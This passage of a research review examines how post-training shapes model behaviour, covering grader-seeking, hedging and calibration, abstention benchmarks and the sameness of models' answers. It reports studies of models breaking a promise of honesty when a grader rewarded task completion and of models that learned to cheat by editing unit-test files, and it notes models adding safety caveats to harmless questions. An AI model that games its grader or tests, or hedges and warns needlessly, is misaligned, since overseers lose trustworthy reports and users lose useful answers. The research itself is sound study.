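| What the invented documents described | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

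The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it had seen any documents. Reading that OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty therefore did little to make the model honest, but it kept its promise nine times in ten after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also showed a large gap for the late version and a small one for the early version.

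Højmark and colleagues' documents described a program that grades code, so a model can learn to put its grader first without human preference data. The experiment included no matching run on human preferences, so it doesn't show that human approval has a weaker effect. The researchers suggest that a chat model trained on human feedback might track its graders most closely in conversation, but they did not test this. Their tasks were mostly short, and all four versions came from a single run.

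They also tried their method on models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks with unit tests. These models had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On one coding habit, the average lean toward the grader was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

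In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong contributor vigji (2026) independently applied the method to Olmo 3 and did not reproduce the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model may reflect a poor set-up. Even so, grader-seeking does not look like an inevitable result of training with verifiable rewards.

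### Traits that spread with the reward

Training that checks answers only for correctness can still change a model's tone. Suppose half of a model's answers are firm and half are hedged, and 60% of the firm ones are correct compared with 40% of the hedged ones. If training kept only the correct answers, 60% of them would be firm, up from half. The model may then use the same firm tone on questions where firm answers are no more likely to be correct than hedged ones.

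*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. As in Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy, the change depends on the covariance between the trait and success. In a simulation using GRPO, the reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. A separate trait that did not affect the reward still became more common when it was positively correlated with that quality, and less common when the correlation was negative. The trait could not spread if no answer showed it at the start.

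Teun van der Weij and colleagues address the same question for large models in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures how much each training pressure contributes to a trait's rise or fall. They use it to predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward. For example, working out what the grader checks can help with almost any task, while a trick for one type of spreadsheet problem helps only with that type.

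This complicates the plan to stop models from trying to please the grader by adding more kinds of checkable tasks. Lambert estimates that current training uses about a million environments. Each new check may rule out some wrong answers while strengthening the general habit of looking for what the check rewards. Better checks limit the damage, since pleasing an accurate grader requires being right, but they don't settle how the model will behave when it expects no check.

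Grading in general, then, is enough to produce guessing and grader-seeking. Human approval adds a further problem, because the errors most likely to survive are those that people find convincing. But a grader who had to read a model's reasoning would also object long before it became unreadable, and a check on the final answer alone provides no such restraint. Wen and colleagues' readers, for example, were left unsure by models that had been rewarded only for correct answers. In many recent models, the reasoning written out before an answer has drifted into odd or apparently nonsensical language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that training on verifiable rewards sets no limit on this drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning does, and that developers cannot restrain the drift without also restraining the expected reward. In Koller's experiments, the drift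 appeared when models learned reasoning that training could not simply draw out of the base model.

### Questions without an answer key

These checks don't cover most advice, explanation and writing, but researchers are trying to extend them. Kalai and colleagues suggest grading a long answer, such as a biography, by how many falsehoods it contains. This would make each factual claim checkable in principle, but a grader would still have to judge whether the biography left out anything important.

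Other researchers still judge the quality of the answer but also score the model's reasoning. *R2-Write* (2026), for example, trains a model for open-ended writing with one reward for the finished text and another for the reasoning that led to it. Both rewards rose together over 400 steps. The model's responses gradually became shorter, while those of a comparison model trained without this preparation became longer. This is some evidence against padding. But a piece of writing has no correct answer to compare it with, so the rising scores show that the model satisfied its graders, not that readers would be better informed.

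A third approach rewards the desired character directly. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness about their own thinking, and reported broad improvements on alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. The gains carried over to subjects outside the training scenarios and held up better when prompts pressed the model to adopt a harmful persona. They found much weaker improvement in other models and attribute this mainly to the quality of their artificial training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

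## Hedging and confidence in released models

Users complain that assistants sound too sure about facts and too guarded about opinions. Training could cause both faults, since some graders penalise doubtful wording while others reward it, and pass-or-fail scoring favours guessing over saying "I don't know". Most released models have gone through several kinds of training, so researchers can't tell from a model's behaviour which grader is responsible. They can still test whether the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong.

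### Ways of measuring a hedge

The simplest way to measure hedging is to count phrases such as "might" and "I think", but a count doesn't show whether a model hedges when it should.

Researchers can also ask the model how confident it is, group its answers by the confidence it reports, and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. If a model reports 90% confidence in 100 answers and gets 70 right, the gap is 20 percentage points. But a model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has no calibration error, even though its reports don't help anyone find the wrong answers.

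AUROC measures that ability. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer expresses more doubt than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means that every wrong answer expresses more doubt than every right one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Finally, researchers can record how often a model abstains, either by declining to answer or by asking what the user means. They need to report this rate alongside the error rate, because a model that never answers would have an error rate of zero.

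Few people ask an assistant to state its confidence as a percentage, so for most users the relevant evidence is the wording a model uses when it isn't asked how confident it is.

### Unprompted hedges on factual questions

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured this wording in five models with publicly available weights: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. Its 142 factual questions came from existing tests; 78 covered general knowledge, and most of the rest covered medicine or common misconceptions.

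Each model got every question in two forms with the same correct answer. For example, one question's full form asks which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, while its reduced form asks only, "Of which tribe was this chief?" A sensible response to the reduced form is to ask which chief the user means. Two raters sorted the answers into hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", or a plain statement) and assertive ("definitely").

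| Form of the question | Wrong answers with a hedge | Right answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Reduced | 27.3% | 16.4% |
| Both together | 24.7% | 11.1% |

The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56, largely because hedges were rare. In about 70% of random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, either both had a hedge or neither did.

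The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the reduced questions. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for full questions. They hedged these wrong answers only slightly more often than wrong answers to full questions, and the difference could be due to chance. The models mentioned the missing information or stated their assumptions in only 27 of the 471 answers.

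The same five models often added warnings when a topic sounded dangerous. Sadi and colleagues asked 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia. The answers included a safety caveat 90.8% of the time when the user gave no identity, 94.4% when the user claimed to be a physician and 89.6% when the user claimed to be a pharmacology researcher. Many of these caveats were surely appropriate, but the contrast suggests that the models' caution depended more on the topic than on the chance of error.

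Some features of the study may have lowered the amount of hedging it found. The models were instructed to answer "accurately and concisely", and the three that can reason at length used their lowest setting. "Likely" did not count as a hedge, though many readers would take it as one. The raters initially agreed only moderately about hedging (0.498, where 1 is perfect agreement). After rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again, they agreed on all 359 shared answers. This shows that they applied the same rule, but the rule may not match what readers notice.

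The questions also matter, because fourteen of them referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw. Others came from TruthfulQA, where the falsehoods are common in a model's training text, so the model may have no sign that it is wrong.

The study can't show that preference training made the wording uninformative, because it did not include the same models before that training. It also can't show whether the models' own probabilities were a better guide, because the service that ran the models did not return them. Sadi and colleagues cite earlier findings that models' stated uncertainty agrees only moderately with their internal uncertainty. The five models also differed, even within one family. Gemma 3 left 80.9% of its errors unhedged, while its successor, Gemma 4, left 60.8%.

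### Abstaining when instructed to

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions in subjects such as law, health and software engineering. The models can't search the web, and they are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

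The firm calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

A rate of 59% means that when the model failed to give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time instead of abstaining or answering in part. It does not mean that 59% of all the model's answers are false.

In autumn 2026 the firm used a revised test, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes as leaving out questions that had become too easy. The test has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The Gemini and Claude figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the GPT-6.2 figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

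| Model | Effort setting | Wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Max | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Commercial assistants normally go through preference training, yet their rates range from 4% to 59%. If Google's models went through it too, then preference training does not always produce a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know. Cohere's Command A+ also had a low rate, at 14%.

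The spread doesn't rule out that preference training tends to encourage guessing. Google may have countered such a tendency with other training, and the developers' recipes differ in many ways. A model that abstains when its instructions favour abstaining might also guess more in ordinary conversation. Sadi and colleagues' models had no such instruction, so their study measures whether a model signals doubt by default, while the other measures whether it can abstain when told to.

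A low rate can also have a downside, because a model that abstains too readily withholds answers it would have got right. Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and Carbon 58%. Carbon may have more knowledge, or it may answer more often when its confidence is low. The published score for Opus 5.5 implies that it answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly.

Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The next table shows each model's score per 100 questions, calculated from the published figures. A correct answer earns one point, a partial answer or an abstention earns nothing, and an error incurs one of the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed.

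| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 58 | 65 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 | 48 |
| 3 | 42 | 44 | 13 |
| 9 | 29 | 17 | −91 |

Opus 5.5 comes first if errors cost nothing, and Carbon leads when they cost one or three points. Argon, which knows or reveals the least, leads when an error costs nine points. (The models did not know these penalties and might have answered differently if they had.)

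Models have improved on this test. In 2025 Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models, and only three gave more correct answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, with one point deducted for each error. GPT-5 at high effort tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. About a year later Carbon scored 54 on a version of the test without the easiest questions.

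The improvement has not been steady. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the earlier version of the test, OpenAI had cut its rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. On the revised test, GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50%, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 59% even though it ranked second in accuracy among all the models tested.

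Developers now have a reason to care about the rate because it counts toward the firm's main ranking. Accuracy on this test makes up 10% of a model's overall score, and avoiding wrong guesses another 5%. Under those weights, a model with Carbon's results would raise its overall score by answering another question only if it were at least 58% sure of the answer. The ranking therefore sets something like the confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues wanted, but the threshold varies by model and the instructions don't state it.

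### Contested and advisory questions

People often complain that assistants won't commit themselves on questions of opinion. Sadi and colleagues also gave their five models 100 opinion questions. Raters judged most answers to fully worded questions (67.8%) to be balanced, but only 27.0% of answers to questions with missing information. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models took sides more often, because they may have asked what the user meant.

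A balanced answer is accurate when the evidence is evenly divided, so balance alone doesn't show whether an answer is evasive. A better test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes too.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, built such a test. For each question, they wrote one passage supporting an opinion and another supporting its opposite. They had a user assert the original opinion with one of three levels of authority, as in "As a doctor, you should agree with me". A good answer follows whichever passage the model has read and ignores the user's claim to authority. A small language model compared the two answers to each question and estimated the probability that they contradicted each other. A probability near 0 means reversing the evidence made little difference to the answer.

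Seven models scored between 0.19 and 0.29 on opinion and political questions, and between 0.29 and 0.45 on mathematics and physics. In the examples that the researchers accepted for training, answers written without user pressure averaged 0.957, partly because the researchers had discarded questions whose two answers did not clearly conflict. The models could therefore follow the evidence on such questions, but they mostly did not reverse their answers when a user claimed authority.

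A model can score low because it agrees with the user both times or because it gives answers so vague that they fit both passages. The small language model may also miss contradictions between long answers, which would lower all the scores.

A second score helps separate these explanations. It adds the share of answers containing a noncommittal phrase to the average probability that an answer supports the user's opinion. On opinion questions, it was 0.21 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.18 for Qwen3, both of which reason at length, and 0.07 for Llama 3.1. Since the phrases are only part of the total, they appeared in at most about a fifth of any model's answers. Explicit hedging was therefore not the usual response, although a list of phrases will miss vague answers that use none of them.

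The two models that reason at length were among the best at resisting pressure on factual questions, but they scored highest for hedging and agreement on opinion questions. Evidently, a model that is good at problems with checkable answers will not necessarily commit to an answer when it cannot be checked.

### The case for softer wording

Some hedges are accurate because people disagree. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where both the top-ranked comment and an AI model had blamed the asker, yet participants in their experiment took the asker's side 27% of the time. An answer that presents its verdict as the only reasonable one overstates how much readers agree.

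Hedging can also make criticism easier to accept. Psychologists use the term "conversational receptiveness" for wording that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. People can show it by acknowledging the other person's position, pointing out areas of agreement and softening claims, even when they disagree firmly. In the medical example, a receptive answer might be gentle without making the figure less precise, as in "It's easy to see why 95% seems right, because the test catches every case, but your chance of being ill is about 2%."

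Isley and colleagues tested whether people value receptiveness. They took 100 replies that blamed the asker, half written by people and half by models, and had models rewrite each one to be more receptive while keeping the verdict. Then 200 participants compared five pairs each. Rewriting raised the quality ratings of the human replies by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale, but those of the model replies by only 0.13 points, probably because the model replies were already much more receptive. Participants also thought the asker would be more likely to listen to the rewritten replies.

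The gain for human replies was slightly larger, at 1.66 points, among participants who thought the asker was in the wrong, so sympathy for the asker did not drive this result. But the rewritten replies may have been more fluent as well as more receptive, and the study recorded what participants expected the asker to do, not what anyone did.

These findings make the evidence on graders harder to interpret, because a rater who picks the softer of two replies with the same verdict isn't necessarily trading accuracy for comfort. Some tests of sycophancy would still penalise the softer reply. When the researchers made human comments more receptive, automated measures of "social sycophancy" rose sharply, although the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases.

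But softening a model's tone can also make its judgement more lenient. To measure this, Isley and colleagues gave models two accounts of each conflict, the asker's own and a neutral one in the third person. A score of 0.5 means the asker's account made no overall difference to how much blame the model assigned, and a higher score means the model favoured the asker. Claude Sonnet 5 started at 0.47 and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 0.49. When the researchers told the models to be more receptive, the scores rose to 0.56 and 0.54.

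A two-step method mostly avoided the problem. The model first wrote its answer as usual, then used a separate tool to rewrite it in more receptive language while staying faithful to the original judgement. Both models became much more receptive, but their scores hardly changed, at 0.48 and 0.50. A model can apparently adopt a considerate tone and still judge independently, provided that it makes its judgement first.

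A score near 0.5 doesn't prove that a model is decisive, because a model that blamed both sides equally in every conflict would also score 0.5. The method preserves whatever verdict the model reached in its first draft, including an evasive one.

### Calibration after GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that post-training can make a model's confidence less reliable. OpenAI compared the probability GPT-4 gave each option on multiple-choice exam questions with how often that option was right. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, was 0.007 before post-training, which included RLHF, and 0.074 afterwards.

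Sharpening can produce this kind of loss. Suppose a model gives 70% to one answer and 30% to another, and the first answer is right in 70% of such cases. If training cubes both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%, as a preference for typical answers could do, the first rises to 93%. The model still prefers the same answer and is still right 70% of the time, but it is now overconfident by 23 percentage points.

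The result concerns one model from 2023 and one kind of question. It shows a change in probabilities that most users never see, so it doesn't establish that GPT-4's wording became less informative. It also covers all of post-training, so it can't separate the effect of human preferences from that of imitating example answers.

The same comparison is harder to make with current models. Many services don't return the probabilities, as Sadi and colleagues found. Many models also reason at length before they answer. That reasoning has often settled on one option before the model gives its final letter, so the letter's probability is a poor measure of how doubtful the question was. Recent work therefore relies more on whether models abstain and on what they write.

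Developers can train a model to report its confidence honestly by scoring the report along with the answer. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the confidence that the model states. One suitable reward is

c − (c − q)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters have long used. If the model's true chance of being right is p, its expected reward is

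p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average score is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p, where the score is p². A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if it says 60%, but only 0.24 if it says 95%. Overstating and understating confidence both lower its score. The model also scores higher when it is right more often, so it has no reason to give poor answers and call them doubtful. An answer that commits to nothing scores at most zero, so the model doesn't gain by being evasive either.

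Damani and colleagues (2025) trained models with this reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Calibration improved without a loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions not used in training. Training on correctness alone made calibration worse, which is further evidence that overconfidence can have causes other than human raters.

The method needs an answer key, so it can't directly score advice or opinions. It also teaches a model to state a number, and a user who sees only the prose won't benefit unless it reflects that number. Later preference training could undo the gain if its graders dislike wording that expresses doubt. DeVilling cites earlier work in which rewarding "I don't know" made models more truthful, but users found them less helpful.

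For questions without an answer key, Mohsin and colleagues rewarded models for following the evidence. Part of their reward measures whether an answer contradicts the one the model gave for the same passage without pressure from a user. This discourages caving in, but on its own it would encourage vagueness, because an answer that makes no claims can't contradict the other answer.

A simplified example shows how the other parts of the reward help. Suppose the passage contradicts the user's opinion and each part has a weight of one. An answer earns one point for not contradicting the answer given without pressure and another for supporting it. A third part adds a point for taking the position the passage supports and subtracts one for taking the opposite position. Following the passage then earns 3 points, a vague answer earns 1 and agreeing with the user earns −1. A model that would follow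 the passage less than half the time scores higher on average by staying vague. The researchers therefore also subtracted points for noncommittal phrases and for supporting the user's opinion. The three totals become 3, 0 and −2, and committing to an answer scores higher on average once the model's chance of following the passage exceeds 40%.

Even with such penalties, training could make the models evasive. Without a minimum length, they tended toward hedged replies of fewer than 60 tokens, and the scores became too similar for GRPO, the training method, to work. The researchers fixed this by first training the models to imitate answers based on the evidence, and by giving the drift penalty a weight of 0.2.

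After training, the models changed their answers more when the evidence changed. On opinion questions, the contradiction score rose from 0.27 to 0.35 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.19 to 0.27 for Mistral-7B. Their scores for hedging and agreement fell by more than half, from 0.21 to 0.08 and from 0.10 to 0.04. The same language model helped calculate both the rewards and these scores, so some improvement was to be expected. In a separate, more convincing test, users suggested wrong answers in ways the training had not covered, and the models' tendency to adopt them fell by up to 17 points.

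All the training passages supported one side, so a firm answer was always appropriate. The penalty for noncommittal phrases applied regardless of the evidence, so a model trained this way might answer just as firmly when the evidence is mixed. Adding passages with conflicting evidence, and rewarding answers that describe the conflict, would test whether a model can learn when to commit to an answer.

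## How alike models' answers are, and which training stage makes them so

The last of the five predictions was that models trained on similar scores would drift toward the same few answers. Agreement on one of many equally good answers is evidence for this, because it shows a pull toward the conventional. For example, if a hundred models asked to name a tree all answer "oak", correctness can't explain the agreement, since "birch" would be just as good. Agreement that the user with the positive test has about a 2% chance of illness doesn't count as evidence, because the models agree on the right answer.

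A model can give similar answers to the same question each time, and its answers can also resemble those of other models. A user who asks one model for ten ideas may get the same idea reworded. Someone who asks three models the same question can be misled if they take the models' agreement as confirmation.

### Similarity scores and their baseline

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. The researchers compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two texts with the same meaning get a similarity score close to 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

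When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers matched word for word. Asked for a motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

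Jiang and colleagues also tested whether automated graders give similar scores to equally good answers. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with scores from language models, reward models and AI judges. The scores followed people's ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. A reward model may therefore score one answer above others that people like equally, and strong optimisation would exaggerate the effect of that accidental difference in score.

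This does not show that graders favour typical answers, because the test did not measure how typical the favoured answers were. Part of the weaker match is also expected, because when people's average ratings hardly differ, small errors in those averages matter more and even a good grader's scores will correlate with them less. Zhang and colleagues' finding that human raters lean toward typical text is more direct evidence.

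Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to the comparison with unrelated requests. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and usually a tone, whatever ideas they contain. The researchers therefore selected pairs of answers from the original study that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of pairs scored above 0.8, depending on whether an AI model or a clustering program had sorted the ideas.

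Some excess similarity remains after this correction. In the original study, 61% of pairs of answers to the same request had similarity scores above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The models do repeat ideas, but a score above 0.8 is much weaker evidence of repetition than it first seemed.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had an AI model read the time metaphors and record what each compared time to. In answers from 43 of the original models, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving, so there was one dominant metaphor and many rare ones rather than two clusters. But time was an extreme example. On 15 newer models, it was among the least varied of twelve topics.

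Nobody knows how these figures compare with those for human writers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so many human writers might well use that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for three prompts but did not use them as a baseline, because they suspected most submissions came from AI models.

In their re-examination, Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that developers need to fix the problem in training. They reworded the request for a metaphor in five ways, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five wordings made the answers more varied on most measures. Among answers that an AI model could assign to an idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34% with the most effective wordings. But rewording may not add many new ideas, since the estimated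 number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The researchers did not assess whether the new metaphors were any good.

Embedding scores can also mislead about trends. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to judge 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity correlated at only 0.42 with people's ratings of how similar the meanings were, compared with 0.61 for a method that matches individual sentences.

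The researchers then compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026. Over that period, different models' answers moved 10% closer together by the embedding measure but almost 10% further apart by the sentence-matching measure. Individual models repeated themselves more on most of the study's 25 measures, which also covered vocabulary, grammar and layout.

### One-word answers

Parikh (2026) avoids similarity scores in *The One-Word Census* by asking models for a single word, so two answers either match or don't. The October 2026 version put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models from more than twenty laboratories, usually eight times each.

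In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the answers. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and carrot 92% for vegetables. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%. When the prompt allowed any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

The one-word format did not create these favourites. When Parikh dropped the length limit and counted the first tree named in each reply, oak still made up 95%. Word frequency alone does not explain the favourites either. "Potato" is more common in ordinary text than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. If the models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have averaged 12% of the total instead of 63%.

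Parikh scores each model by how surprising its answers are, given what the other models said:

surprisal = −log₂ [(times the other models gave the answer + 1) / (number of their answers + number of distinct answers)]

The added 1 keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. For example, the 105 models gave 816 valid answers to "Pick a word", using 122 distinct words, and 372 of the answers were "serendipity". If a new model's answer is also "serendipity", its surprisal is −log₂(373/938), or 1.33 bits. "Lantern", which appeared 24 times, would score 5.23 bits, and a word no other model gave would score about 9.9. Each extra bit means the answer is half as likely among the other models.

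Averaged over all categories, scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open model. Models from the leading US laboratories averaged 1.54, while six that enthusiasts or small developers had tuned for personality averaged 2.50. This fits the idea that heavy post-training makes models conventional, but the models in these groups also differ in size, age and training data. Some of the conventionality comes from how providers run the models. Switching off written reasoning in 25 models that can answer with or without it raised their average from 1.54 to 2.10.

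Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 of the categories, using an older study that asked US students to list examples of each. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' first responses in 18 of the 20. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students listed oak as their first tree. About one in seven students listed orange as their first fruit, but only 3 of 828 model answers were orange.

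The comparison is imperfect because the students listed as many examples as they could, while each model was asked several times and gave one word each time. The students were also a narrow group, surveyed around 2004. A more diverse group would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap. The gap remains when only each model's most frequent answer is counted. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the top answer then made up 75% of the models' answers and 34% of people's.

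One of the two exceptions shows that people also give similar answers when they share a reason to. When asked to name a country, two thirds of the students named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and spread their choices over Japan, France, Canada and others.

When asked for something unusual, models often give the same unusual answers. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) found similar repetition in stories that 20 models wrote in four languages. Two characters picked at random from one model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time, and names such as Elara and Elias recurred. Banning the overused names led the models to overuse others.

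Mozo Quesada and colleagues had more success when they prompted a model for five sets of names with probabilities, much as in Verbalized Sampling, and then favored sets whose names the model had rarely used. The rate of shared names fell to 0.4%. So the models could produce many suitable names, but they rarely did by default.

### Which stage removes the variety

The claim that preference training makes models' answers more alike goes back to Robert Kirk and colleagues' 2023 study of RLHF. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that the study found less variety in summaries after RLHF, but no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. The claim has since been made more broadly than those findings support.

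Some developers of open models publish a copy of the model after each stage of training, so researchers can compare the stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 along three training routes. The Think route trains a model that reasons before it answers, and the Instruct route trains one that answers directly. Both go through SFT, then preference optimisation with DPO, then training on verifiable rewards. The third route, RL-Zero, applies only verifiable rewards to the base model.

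The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, from school mathematics to short stories, and used embeddings to measure how far apart the answers were in meaning. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to embeddings is weaker here because answers to the same prompt share a topic at every stage, so the shared topic can't explain a change between stages. The table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's variety.

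| Route | SFT | Preference optimisation | Verifiable rewards | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

SFT removed more variety than any other stage in both full routes. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep loss in Think to its data, about 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct route drew on more sources, including several versions of GPT. Its SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT and recovered about 40% of the lost variety, so Instruct's 38% loss is what remained after that recovery.

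Preference optimisation (DPO) removed much less variety from Think's answers than from Instruct's, but SFT had already left Think with less to lose. After SFT, Think had 38% of its original variety, and DPO removed about a tenth of that. Instruct had 62%, and DPO removed more than a third of that. The researchers suggest that DPO has little effect once a model's answers are all alike, because the preferred and rejected answers then differ very little.

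The 93% for RL-Zero does not establish that training with verifiable rewards preserves variety. The RL-Zero models may have kept their variety partly because training changed them so little. They solved 50–61% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think, and an AI judge rated their stories no better than the base model's. In the Instruct route, the final stage, which used verifiable rewards, alone removed 37% of the base model's variety on the mathematics problems.

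Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning makes answers more alike, by having the Think models answer without it. Accuracy fell, by as much as 32% on some tests, but the answers did not become more varied. The loss of variety is in the model's learned probabilities, so switching to direct answers can't undo it.

### Removing errors and narrowing among right answers

Losing variety is harmless when the lost answers were wrong. A base model that gets a sum wrong in half its attempts, each time in a different way, will give more varied answers than a model that always gets it right. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing by measuring variety among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones, on six sets of tasks with checkable answers.

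Suppose variety among all answers falls from 0.30 to 0.10 during training, while variety among the correct ones falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The first drop is 0.20 and the second is 0.10, so half the lost variety comes from correct answers becoming more alike and the other half from getting rid of wrong ones.

| Type of task | Share of the loss that was narrowing among right answers |
|---|---|
| Following instructions about format (IFEval) | 83% |
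| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

So most of the loss of variety on programming tasks was an improvement, at least by this measure. By measures designed for code, though, the trained models' correct programs were built in similar ways, so the result depends on which differences matter to the user. On mathematics and formatting, most of the loss was real narrowing. This breakdown covers post-training as a whole, so we can't tell from it how much of the narrowing came from preference optimisation.

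Stories and advice can't be split this way because no check separates right answers from wrong ones. An AI judge preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, while the stories' variety fell by 63%. Some of the lost variety must have come from bad stories, but nobody has measured how much came from good ones.

Sampling several answers and taking the most common one can improve accuracy, but it can help less when a model's answers are alike, even if each answer is good. On the school mathematics problems, this method raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think was already right 93% of the time and its 16 answers were nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, it made every model less accurate, because the models tended to repeat the falsehoods that the questions invite. In the medical example, a model that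 has settled on 95% would give that wrong answer ten times out of ten, and a user who asked again to be sure would become more confident in it.

### The census's results by stage

Parikh ran the same one-word test on open models at each training stage and scored their answers against the pool of 105 models. The scores measure how conventional a model has become, not how much it repeats itself.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | After verifiable rewards |
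|---|---|---|---|---|
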